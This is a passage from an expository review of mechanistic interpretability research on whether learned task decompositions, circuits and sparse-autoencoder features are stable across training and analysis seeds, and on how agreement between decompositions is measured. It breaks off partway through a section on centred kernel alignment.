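# Stability of learned task decompositions across runs, and what instability implies for interpretability claims

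## What does it mean for a network to split a task, and for the split to be stable?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the network does its task well. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, and they can measure how often the trained network is right, but they can't tell from this how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output.

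Researchers often explain a network as splitting a large task into smaller ones, solving them in separate places, and combining the results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most work of this kind studies one model, often at one moment of its training. Whether the same split would appear if someone retrained the network from a new random start is a separate question from whether it would appear if someone repeated the analysis on the same network. Published work often fails to distinguish the two.

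### Two ways to find the odd one out

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses a task that illustrates the idea of a split. The network receives four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks that rule, and the network has to pick it out. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, compares the lists pair by pair, and chooses the image least like the rest.

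The images vary in two properties, "inside" and "in contact", so there are four types: both, only inside, only in contact, and neither. Only images with both properties follow the rule. A network can solve the task by checking the properties separately, with one detector for "inside", another for "in contact", and a further step that combines them. It can also store a template of what a rule-following image looks like as a whole and flag any image that doesn't match. A network that uses a template has learned the conjunction, and no part of it separately detects whether one shape is inside the other.

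Both networks could score close to 100 percent, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Mistakes on unfamiliar inputs can't reliably distinguish them either. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a system that represents shape and colour separately but still labels a blue circle red, because it assigns blue a low prior probability.

Lepori and colleagues therefore look inside the network for a small set of weights that is enough to judge "inside". They test those weights on problems where the odd image fails only on "inside" and on problems where it fails only on "in contact". If the network has two detectors, the selected weights should do well on the "inside" problems and badly on the others, and deleting them from the full network should produce the reverse pattern. If the network has a template, neither step should produce a large difference between the two kinds of problem. They found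 such differences in many of their networks, though not for every rule.

### What counts as a part

"Inside" and "in contact" are subtasks, smaller computations whose results the network uses to solve the whole task. A module is a part of the network whose removal mainly damages one subtask. A task decomposition is a division of the task into subtasks, along with the parts of the network said to carry them out. Two analysts can agree on the subtasks and still disagree about the parts, for instance if both report an "inside" detector but in different layers.

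A decomposition is an analyst's claim about a network, and it may be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the computation the network performs. Researchers test this by deleting or altering a part and checking whether the result is what the decomposition predicts. Stability is the degree to which repeated runs return the same decomposition, up to renaming of its parts. A stable decomposition can still be unfaithful, since a method could give the same wrong answer every time. The definition allows for renaming because swapping any two hidden units in a layer, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*), so unit 12 in one network has no special connection to unit 12 in another.

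What counts as a "part" depends on the method. Lepori and colleagues use a search that returns a set of weights. If θ is the trained network's weights and m is a mask of zeros and ones of the same length, their entry-by-entry product, θ ⊙ m, keeps the weights where the mask is one and sets the rest to zero. The search keeps θ fixed and adjusts m until θ ⊙ m can do the subtask with as few weights as possible. The complement, θ ⊙ (1 − m), is the network with that part deleted. One limitation is that the analyst must name the subtask before searching for it.

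Circuit discovery treats a network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. It returns a circuit, the subgraph said to produce a given behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is a standard test case in the field. The median circuit in that study keeps 200 of them.

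A third family of methods returns a list of features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, that is taken to represent one property of the input. Single neurons often can't be read this way because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to approximate activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the vector of activations, the columns of D are the features, and z lists their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. The analyst then has to work out what each feature stands for, generally by looking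 at the inputs that activate it most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

Parameter decomposition works on the weights instead of the activations. It writes them as a sum of components, few of which are needed on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) asks that the components add up to the original weights, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that each component be simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stiffer condition: any selection of components that includes the important ones must be enough to compute the output, whichever of the unimportant ones happen to come along. (Both works apply the word "faithful" to the adding-up property, which is a much weaker thing than faithfulness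 in the sense above.)

For an agent that acts over many steps, the natural part is a stretch of behaviour rather than any of these objects. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, an option is a reusable skill with its own policy and stopping rule. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives the standard definition as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the skill may begin, π is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. An analysis that looks for options returns a segmentation of behaviour, such as steps 1 to 20 for fetching a key and steps 21 to 35 for walking to the door. Some segmentation always exists because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a single action is itself a one-step option, but the interesting options are longer.

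### Where disagreement comes from

Suppose two decompositions of "the same" network differ. At least three things might have varied between them.

The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing it produces a different network. Bali and colleagues ask whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller language models and five of each of the largest, changing only the seed between copies.

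The analysis seed fixes the random choices of a method applied to an already trained network. An SAE, for example, has its own seed because it is a network that starts from random weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained several SAEs on one layer of a single GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features and a different seed. GPT-2 stays the same, so a difference between two dictionaries can't come from a difference in the network under study.

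That leaves the data and settings that the analyst supplies. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explain how these affect the circuit in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A typical circuit search gives each edge an importance score on each input, averages the scores over a sample of inputs, and then applies a selection rule, such as a threshold, to decide which edges to keep. The circuit therefore depends on the sample and the rule as well as the network. To measure the effect of the sample, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and reran the whole search on each new dataset. Mahale's study focuses on the settings. It tests combinations of options for seven choices that a competent analyst has to make, including how to disable a component and how to score the damage. Every option comes from a published implementation.

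The analyst controls both sampling and settings, but the two should be treated separately. Disagreement due to sampling should shrink as the sample grows, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, found that agreement between repeated searches rose steadily as the number of images per search increased from 8 to 128. But there is no reason to expect more images to resolve a disagreement between two analysts who disable components in different ways.

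Labels don't reliably identify the source of variation. Mahale's grid has an axis called "seed", but that seed only selects which prompts go into the sample, so it belongs with the data, as Mahale notes.

Now imagine a laboratory that trains the odd-one-out network twice, with two training seeds, and runs the mask search once on each. In one network the "inside" weights sit mostly in early layers, in the other mostly in late ones. Perhaps the networks differ. But perhaps the search would have given two such answers on a single network, if anyone had run it twice. The point is easiest to see with a numerical result Y, for instance the accuracy lost on "inside" problems when one deletes the selected weights. With T for the training seed, and the data and settings held fixed, the variance of Y splits into two terms:

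Var(Y) = Var(E(Y | T)) + E(Var(Y | T))

Here Var(E(Y | T)) measures how much networks differ after averaging repeated analyses of each one, and E(Var(Y | T)) measures how much repeated analyses of the same network vary, on average. A study with one analysis per network can estimate only the sum of the two. Separating the two terms requires several analyses of each of several networks. Lepori and colleagues used this design, though with a small sample of three training seeds and three mask searches per network for each subtask.

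When a study changes both seeds at once, agreement is easier to interpret than disagreement. If the decompositions still match, neither seed can matter much, unless the method returns the same decomposition for every network.

### What a decomposition might support

Which source of variation matters depends on what the decomposition is for. Someone who finds two detectors in an odd-one-out network might go on to claim any of these:

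- Networks of this kind, trained on this task, solve it by detecting "inside" and "in contact" separately.
- This particular network solves it that way.
- Deleting these particular weights will cost this network its grasp of "inside" and leave "in contact" mostly intact.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. For example, nine networks in ten might have two detectors while the one being studied has a template. A prediction about deletion can also fail when the description behind it is correct but incomplete. Bali and colleagues mention that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can contain backup circuitry that becomes active only when the main circuit fails, so removing the correct part may change little. Olah and colleagues treat prediction as the test of understanding, so that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to say what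 editing its weights will do. Barez and colleagues are more cautious and warn that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests doesn't guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. These positions are compatible if one takes a failed prediction as a sign that the analyst had found only some of the relevant parts.

Instability bears on the three claims differently. Biderman and colleagues observe that studying a phenomenon across seeds already treats the details of each seed as noise to be averaged away. That is sensible for a claim about a kind of network, but for a claim about one network, those details may be what is being studied. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar confusion in research on which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Some methods reshuffle the data and retrain, while others hold the finished run fixed, and papers commonly conflate the two even though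 they answer different questions.

### One solution or a family of solutions

Anyone who generalises from one network to others assumes some version of the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it as one of three claims they acknowledged were speculative. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal.

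Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the solutions, but that any given network implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks that all used one general algorithm but differed from seed to seed in which versions of it they learned.

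For the odd-one-out task, strong universality would mean that every retrained network has the same two detectors, built from the same features. Under weak universality, every network would still have an "inside" detector and an "in contact" detector, but one might detect "inside" by following a closed outline and another by comparing sizes and positions. If some training seeds led to two detectors and others to a template, even weak universality would fail, unless we described the family so loosely that it included both. The definition sets no limit on how loose that description can be, and much of the disagreement about universality comes down to the level of detail at which people compare networks.

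Barez and colleagues define weak and strong universality slightly differently. Weak universality is convergence on the same algorithm, whatever internal representations carry it, and strong universality is convergence on the same representations. They judge that patterns recurring across models, tasks and scales support the weak form. The strong form has less support, because the case for it rests mostly on similarity measures that recent work has found fragile. Bali and colleagues regard the choice between the two as unresolved.

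How far universality holds affects which research is worth doing. Olah and colleagues suggest that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

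## Do trained networks divide tasks into separable parts?

A decomposition can be stable across runs only if networks learn one in the first place. Training rewards only correct answers, so a network could spread every subtask across all its weights and score just as well. Experiments since 2020 suggest that many networks separate subtasks to some degree, though rarely completely. How separate the subtasks appear also depends on whether researchers look at neurons, weights or directions in the activations.

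### Weight masking step by step

Much of the early evidence comes from weight masking, the kind of search that Lepori and colleagues ran on their odd-one-out networks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had developed a version of it three years earlier in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020).

The researcher trains a network on the whole task and then freezes its weights. Each weight wᵢ gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)) is the probability of keeping that weight. Csordás and colleagues start these probabilities at 0.9. At each step the procedure draws a zero or a one for every weight, runs the network on examples of a single subtask with the zeroed weights missing, and adjusts the numbers lᵢ to lower

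(error on the subtask) + α Σ lᵢ

The sum pushes every probability down, so a weight stays in the mask only if it helps the subtask enough to outweigh that pressure. A larger α gives a smaller mask. When the search ends, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. Each draw either keeps a weight unchanged or removes it, because fractional values could rescale the weights, which might change the function the network computes.

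The researcher then tests the kept weights alone on both subtasks, and after that the network without them, as in the odd-one-out task.

A mask might create an ability instead of uncovering one, since researchers had already found masks that produce useful behaviour from random, untrained weights. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If masking had changed the computation, the masked half should no longer work with the untouched half. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a very large network. They suspect it had been combining several redundant pathways, and that the half-mask cut these in two.

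### Separate weights, but no reuse

Csordás and colleagues found that, in most cases, ordinary networks used different weights for different functions but did not reuse weights when the same function came up twice.

In one experiment, networks had to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. With only the addition weights kept, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input called for multiplication. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were more closely intertwined in it.

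In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks could have used the same weights for both sums, and the researchers encouraged this in the feedforward network by giving it one pair at a time. It still learned addition separately for each pair. Deleting the weights for the first pair left it with 20 percent accuracy on that pair and 94 percent on the second. The same test left the LSTM with 2 and 100 percent. Whether two computations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether the computations were the same.

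So although these networks had separable parts, the parts did not match the decomposition a person would write down, in which one adder is used twice. Similar results came from SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the full range of commands, then searched for masks using only some of the commands. The masks left out weights that the remaining commands needed, even though both groups followed the same rules. The networks had apparently learned particular combinations of words in addition to, or instead of, general rules.

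Csordás and colleagues also ran an early test of how much the masks depend on the analysis seed. They trained ten image classifiers, picked ten pairs of classes for each, and searched for each pair's mask twice. On average, the two masks shared 93 percent of the weights that appeared in either. They noted that redundant weights in a network would lower this figure even if the method worked perfectly, because different searches would find different copies.

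### The odd-one-out experiments

The network was explicitly trained on addition and multiplication as separate tasks. Lepori and colleagues looked for subtasks within a single task, where networks are never trained to output the intermediate results.

They built three image rules, each combining two of the properties "inside", "in contact" and "number". An image has the "number" property when it contains a given number of shapes. They also built language versions, in which the network picks the ungrammatical sentence out of four. One rule required a subject and verb to agree in number, and the other required a pronoun such as "himself" to agree with the noun it refers to. The subtasks were to detect whether each of the two words was singular or plural.

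Lepori and colleagues used two convolutional image networks, ResNet50 and a wider variant, and a small four-layer language model, BERT-Small. They also tried a vision transformer but dropped it because it never reached 90 percent accuracy on any rule. They trained three networks per architecture and rule, and searched each one three times per subtask. Nearly all the networks solved their task almost perfectly, though one of the three ResNet50s trained on "inside" and "in contact" reached only 76 percent.

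The kept weights did significantly better on their own subtask than on the other in all sixteen combinations of architecture, rule and subtask, but deleting them affected the two subtasks significantly differently in only eight. The clearest case for ResNet50 was the rule joining "inside" and "number", where deleting the weights for either subtask mainly damaged that subtask. For ResNet50 on the rule joining "number" and "in contact", deleting the contact weights largely spared number, but deleting the number weights had no clear selective effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that these networks handle contact in a small module and number more diffusely. Their own counts of kept weights fit this poorly, since the contact masks were many times larger than the number masks in two of the three networks.

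The controls show why the deletion test matters more. Lepori and colleagues repeated the mask searches on networks with random weights and still found weights that did one subtask and not the other. But deleting those weights had a different effect than in trained networks. In a random ResNet50, deletion reduced accuracy to chance on both subtasks, and in a random BERT-Small it often damaged the wrong one. So good performance by the kept weights alone is weak evidence that the trained network uses them.

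Three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from these random controls. One was "number" in the mixed case above. The other two were "inside" and "in contact" from the rule that joins them, so the textbook example of a split is among the less well supported, at least in ResNet50.

The procedure may also have favoured finding modules. Lepori and colleagues tuned the search separately for each network and subtask, choosing the settings that gave the largest selective damage on validation data. They reused the trained networks' settings for the random networks, which therefore did not have the same advantage. The tuning also makes it harder to compare training seeds. On the "number" and "in contact" rule, the three contact masks from one ResNet50 each kept about 8 million weights, while those from another each kept about 1 million. This gap could reflect a difference between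 the networks or the different settings chosen for them, including the layer at which masking began.

Lepori and colleagues measured how much repeated masks overlapped in one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number". The three "inside" masks shared between 96 and 99 percent of their weights, depending on the layer, while the three "number" masks shared between 13 and 52 percent. Yet deleting the masked weights had selective effects for both subtasks under this rule. An analyst could therefore be right that the network has a part for "number" but have little basis for saying which weights belong to it.

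Lepori and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks that started from pretrained weights. In the language tasks, pretraining made selective damage more reliable and the results less sensitive to the seeds. It had no clear effect in the image tasks. However, all the pretrained copies of BERT-Small started from the same published weights, so their agreement may reflect that shared starting point more than any general tendency of pretraining to produce modules.

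### When the modules are built in

If ordinary training separates subtasks only partly, one remedy is to supply the modules in advance. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) gave each layer a pool of small networks and a controller that chooses which to run on each input. Mixture-of-experts layers in large language models work similarly.

The usual failure of such designs is module collapse, in which the controller sends nearly all inputs to a few modules. Kirsch and colleagues cite an earlier explanation. A module that gets more inputs early on is trained more, so it becomes a better choice and the controller sends it even more inputs. On this account, a small early lead can decide which modules stay in use, and chance differences between training seeds could easily create that lead.

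Earlier researchers had countered collapse by penalising uneven use of the modules, but Kirsch and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. They store a choice of modules for every training example, occasionally sample alternatives, and keep whichever choice works best. Between these updates, they train both the modules and the controller for many steps. On a toy problem where half the inputs needed a rotation and half a rescaling, each of the two modules took over one operation completely. On a standard corpus of news text, a model that chose one of fifteen modules at each word predicted held-out text better than a model with one fixed module (a perplexity of 230 against 247, where lower is better). Some of its modules specialised in recognisable contexts, such as numerals and the beginnings of sentences. In image classification, modules raised accuracy on the training images but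 not on new ones.

A modular design makes specialisation possible, but training may not produce it. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) measured how far trained networks fall short of ideal specialisation, using synthetic data with a known correct decomposition. Each example came with a label selecting one of R rules, such as a particular weighted sum of two numbers. The modular networks had exactly R modules, so ideally each module would handle a different rule.

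Mittal and colleagues measure collapse and specialisation separately. If p(m) is the share of the work that goes to module m, one of their collapse measures is

C = 1 − R · min p(m)

which is 0 when all modules do equal work and 1 when at least one does nothing. One of their specialisation measures is

S = 1 − I / log R

where I is the mutual information between rule and module, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. This is 0 when each rule has its own module and 1 when the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule. A controller that picks modules at random has no collapse (C = 0) but no specialisation either (S = 1). Suppose instead that there are four equally common rules and four modules, and that two modules take one rule each, another takes two rules, and the last is idle. Then C is 1, although S is only 0.25.

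Mittal et al. trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules, using several training seeds for each task. They compared networks without modules, ordinary modular networks, and modular networks hard-wired to send each rule to its own module. The hard-wired networks usually performed best, so perfect specialisation was possible and useful. Networks that had to learn the assignment only slightly outperformed those without modules, and their collapse and specialisation scores got worse as the number of rules grew. Restricting the controller's input to the rule label helped somewhat, but these networks still fell short of the hard-wired ones.

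Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, had more success with a weaker constraint. They divide a layer of an image classifier into blocks of neurons and let only the most active block respond to each image. One extra training term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours equal use of the blocks overall to prevent collapse. On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as chance would predict, although the network was not given these categories. When all blocks stayed active during training, they still specialised, but they came to depend on one another and couldn't perform the task alone. A block that responds mainly to dogs is therefore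 not necessarily a module that can be removed without much effect on other classes.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

The most recent evidence suggests that some networks seemed to lack separable parts because researchers were testing individual neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons with activations x and y, and uses x + y for one subtask and x − y for another. Silencing either neuron damages both subtasks, but removing the combination x + y damages only the first. The subtasks are separate, but each depends on a combination of neurons rather than on a neuron of its own.

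Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test this idea in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B, and one for everything else. They try three increasingly general kinds of Q, which can only reorder neurons, can rotate the activations, or can be any invertible linear map that doesn't stretch the space too severely. For recurrent networks, they train Q so that a simple readout can perform task A from its block alone, and likewise for B. They then run the network on new trials, and at every time step they set one block to zero, convert back to ordinary activations with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue.

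Their score is a double dissociation index, after the neuropsychological practice of looking for one injury that impairs only one ability and another that impairs only the other. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracy lost on the intended task in the two ablations, and b₁ and b₂ the accuracy lost on the task that should have been spared. The index is

max( min(a₁, a₂) − max(b₁, b₂), 0 )

so the smaller intended loss has to exceed the larger unintended one. Saha and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks of 256 units trained on eleven tasks from neuroscience. One pair of tasks has no obvious computation in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The networks differed in their activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. Softplus can grow without limit, while tanh levels off in both directions.

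| What the map may do | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Group neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Yang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that tanh networks of this type lack modular structure. That still holds at the level of neurons, where even a trained search for the best grouping raised the index only to 0.08. The figures for linear maps are the best that Saha and colleagues obtained across a range of settings, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

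In a separate experiment across training seeds, Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The intact networks were about 87 percent accurate on both. Removing the motion block cut motion accuracy to 51 percent, about chance, and left colour at 84. Removing the colour block cut colour accuracy to 56 percent and left motion at 85. These averages give an index of about 0.28. Here even rotations found almost no separation between the two judgements, and only the more flexible linear maps separated them. Removing the leftover block lowered both accuracies to about 72 percent, so the networks also relied on something the two judgements shared.

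A flexible enough map might produce a separation where none exists, so Saha and colleagues ran two controls. For each of the ten networks, they tried 100 random maps with the same amount of stretching as the learned one. They also retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers. Both controls gave an average index of 0.01 or less. Task pairs that overlap in what they compute, such as a comparison with and without a memory delay, also failed to separate, with a best score of about 0.05.

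The evidence for larger models is less direct. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for the content and artistic style of images, and for the syntax and meaning of sentences. They checked which images or sentences lay close together in each block of directions, but removed nothing from the models. In a vision transformer called Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. When the map could only reorder neurons, the ratio was 1.1. The ResNet family was the main exception, with weak separation under every kind of map. These results show where information is available, but not whether the model depends on it. In Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, for example, removing single directions that predicted the motion or colour signal well changed accuracy by less than half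 a percentage point.

Comparing neurons across training seeds can therefore miss a separation that every network has. The index doesn't compare networks with each other, so ten high scores would show that each network separates motion from colour, but not whether they all do it in the same way.

### The researcher names the subtasks

Like weight masking, the method of Saha and colleagues finds only subtasks that the researcher has named in advance, which limits how much one can conclude from agreement between seeds. If someone searches ten networks for an "inside" part and an "in contact" part, all ten decompositions will use the same two labels because the researcher chose them. The weights assigned to each label can still differ between networks, and the deletion test can still fail. But the search can't reveal that one of the networks divides the task into different subtasks.

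The same caution applies to *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), which trained one network on five rules for binary sequences, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. It then extracted a mask for each rule and found a pattern that recurred across independently trained networks. The network was at least trained explicitly on each of the five rules, so they were a natural choice of categories. "Inside" and "in contact" lack this justification, since a network trained on the combined rule never has to output either one.

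## How is agreement between two decompositions measured?

The parts of a decomposition have no fixed names or order, and a part found in one run may have no counterpart in another. Comparing two runs therefore first requires deciding which parts to pair, and measures of agreement differ largely in how they pair them.

### Pairing features

Li, Yosinski and colleagues faced this problem with ordinary neurons in *Convergent Learning* (2015), and most later measures follow their approach. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy. They then ran the copies on the same images and correlated each unit's activation in one network with that of every unit in the same layer of another. The first layer has 96 units, so comparing two networks at that layer gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations.

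They then paired the units in two ways. The first method matches each unit in network 1 with the unit in network 2 that correlates with it most, so several units can share a partner. The second matches units one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximize the total correlation. The two methods gave most units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces while another uses five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Even when units could share partners, the best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart.

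Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use the same two methods, usually on the features' directions instead of their activity. If run A returns directions a₁ … aₘ and run B returns b₁ … bₘ, the mean max cosine similarity is

M(A→B) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

and the one-to-one score is

H(A, B) = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

where π runs over all ways of giving each feature its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best π efficiently. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the first measure to a 2022 report that compared learned features with known true ones, and dictionaries of different sizes with each other.

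Suppose run A has two features whose cosine with each other is 0.9. Run B has the first of them, plus a direction at right angles to it in the same plane. The cosines are:

| | B's first feature | B's second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A's first feature | 1 | 0 |
| A's second feature | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Both of A's features have B's first feature as their best match, so M(A→B) = (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. One-to-one matching must pair A's second feature with B's second, so H = (1 + 0.44)/2 = 0.72. M(A→B) is higher because it does not depend on B's second feature, which has no close counterpart in A. M(B→A) is also 0.72. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions, which would give 0.83 here.

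In practice the gap tends to be smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) considers one-to-one matching more principled but finds that it paired most features with their nearest neighbours anyway. One-to-one matching has its own weakness, because near-copies of one feature in run A can pair off with near-copies in run B and raise the score. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a variant of its method that produced thousands of duplicates. The variant scored higher than the version without duplicates, and removing them lowered its score.

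Conventions for scoring agreement also vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) ignore the sign of the cosine, so a direction and its opposite count as the same feature. When the dictionaries differ in size, they match only as many pairs as the smaller one has features. A small dictionary whose features all appear in a larger one therefore scores 1, whatever else the larger one contains.

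Cosines between directions make sense only within one network, because retraining changes what each axis of a layer stands for. A low cosine between features of two networks might reflect only that change. Correlating the features' activity on shared inputs, as Li and colleagues did, avoids the problem. The alternative is to align the two layers before computing cosines.

For parameter decomposition, the parts to match are pieces of weight matrices. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices uvᵀ, where v is the input direction and u is the output direction. If two of these pieces are flattened into vectors, their cosine similarity is cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′), so pieces with a similarity of 0.9 in both directions have an overall similarity of only 0.81. The analyst still has to group the pieces into larger components, and the grouping could differ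 between two runs even if every piece matched.

### Comparing groups and circuits

When a decomposition sorts neurons or weight pieces into groups, the usual measure of agreement is the Rand index, which *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) credits to Rand in 1971. The index is the share of all pairs of items that the two runs treat the same way, meaning that both runs put the two items in one group or both separate them. It doesn't require matching the groups in one run to those in the other.

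Suppose one run divides eight neurons into {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g, h}, and another divides them into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f, g, h}. The two runs differ only in where they place d. Of the 28 pairs of neurons, both runs group 9 together and both separate 12, so the Rand index is (9 + 12)/28 = 0.75.

That looks better than it is, because random groupings also agree on many pairs. Hubert and Arabie proposed a correction in 1985:

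adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (1 − expected index)

The expected index comes from shuffling the neurons among groups of the same sizes. The first run puts 12 pairs together and the second puts 13, so by chance both runs would, on average, put the same 12 × 13/28 ≈ 5.6 pairs together and separate the same 8.6 or so. The expected index is therefore 0.505, and the adjusted index is (0.75 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.49. An adjusted index of 1 means identical groupings, 0 means chance agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

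The correction matters more when there are many small groups, because both runs then put nearly every pair in different groups. Two unrelated ways of dividing 100 neurons into 20 groups of five would have a raw index of about 0.92. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example of a randomly filled table with a raw index of 0.677 and an adjusted index of −0.014.

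The adjusted index depends on how a random grouping is defined, as *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) points out. If the eight neurons could fall into any number of groups of any size, with every grouping equally likely, the expected index would be 0.67 and the adjusted one would drop from 0.49 to 0.25. The standard version is reasonable if the method fixes the group sizes, but few methods do. Large groups also dominate the score, as *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows. A module of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and a module of ten contains 45, so the small one could break up completely with little effect on the index.

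For a circuit, or for one module that an analyst cares about, the usual measure is Jaccard overlap:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap J between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 150 have J = 150/250 = 0.6, although each contains three quarters of the other. Csordás and colleagues' figure of 93 percent for repeated masks is a Jaccard overlap. When both circuits come from one network, each edge has a fixed identity, so the analyst doesn't need to match them. When the circuits come from networks trained with different seeds, the analyst has to match the components first, and every wrong match lowers the overlap.

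### The same space divided differently

If two perpendicular features both rotate by 45 degrees within their plane, each new feature has a cosine of 0.71 with its best match among the old ones, so both feature scores are 0.71. But the old and new pairs span the same plane, so they can express the same activations. The scores can be even lower with more features. Four perpendicular features can rotate within their space so that no new feature has a cosine above 0.5 with any old one.

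Subspace overlap measures what the two sets have in common here. Let the columns of U be r perpendicular unit vectors that span the first set of features, and let V do the same for the second. The overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example, all four entries of UᵀV have size 0.71, their squares add up to 2, and the overlap is 2/2 = 1.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reproduced the effect with synthetic data. Of the 100 known features in its 32-dimensional activations, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, even though the runs found related subspaces.

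Subspace overlap can be high even between unrelated subspaces if they are large. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by r/d on average. A dictionary with more features than dimensions usually spans the whole space, and any two dictionaries that do so have an overlap of 1. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the unstable features found in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of roughly 60 percent of the layer's dimension, and random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 0.6.

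Scores that compare whole layers have a similar blind spot. A popular one, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way. If the rows of X and Y are the two layers' activations on those inputs, with the average subtracted, it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

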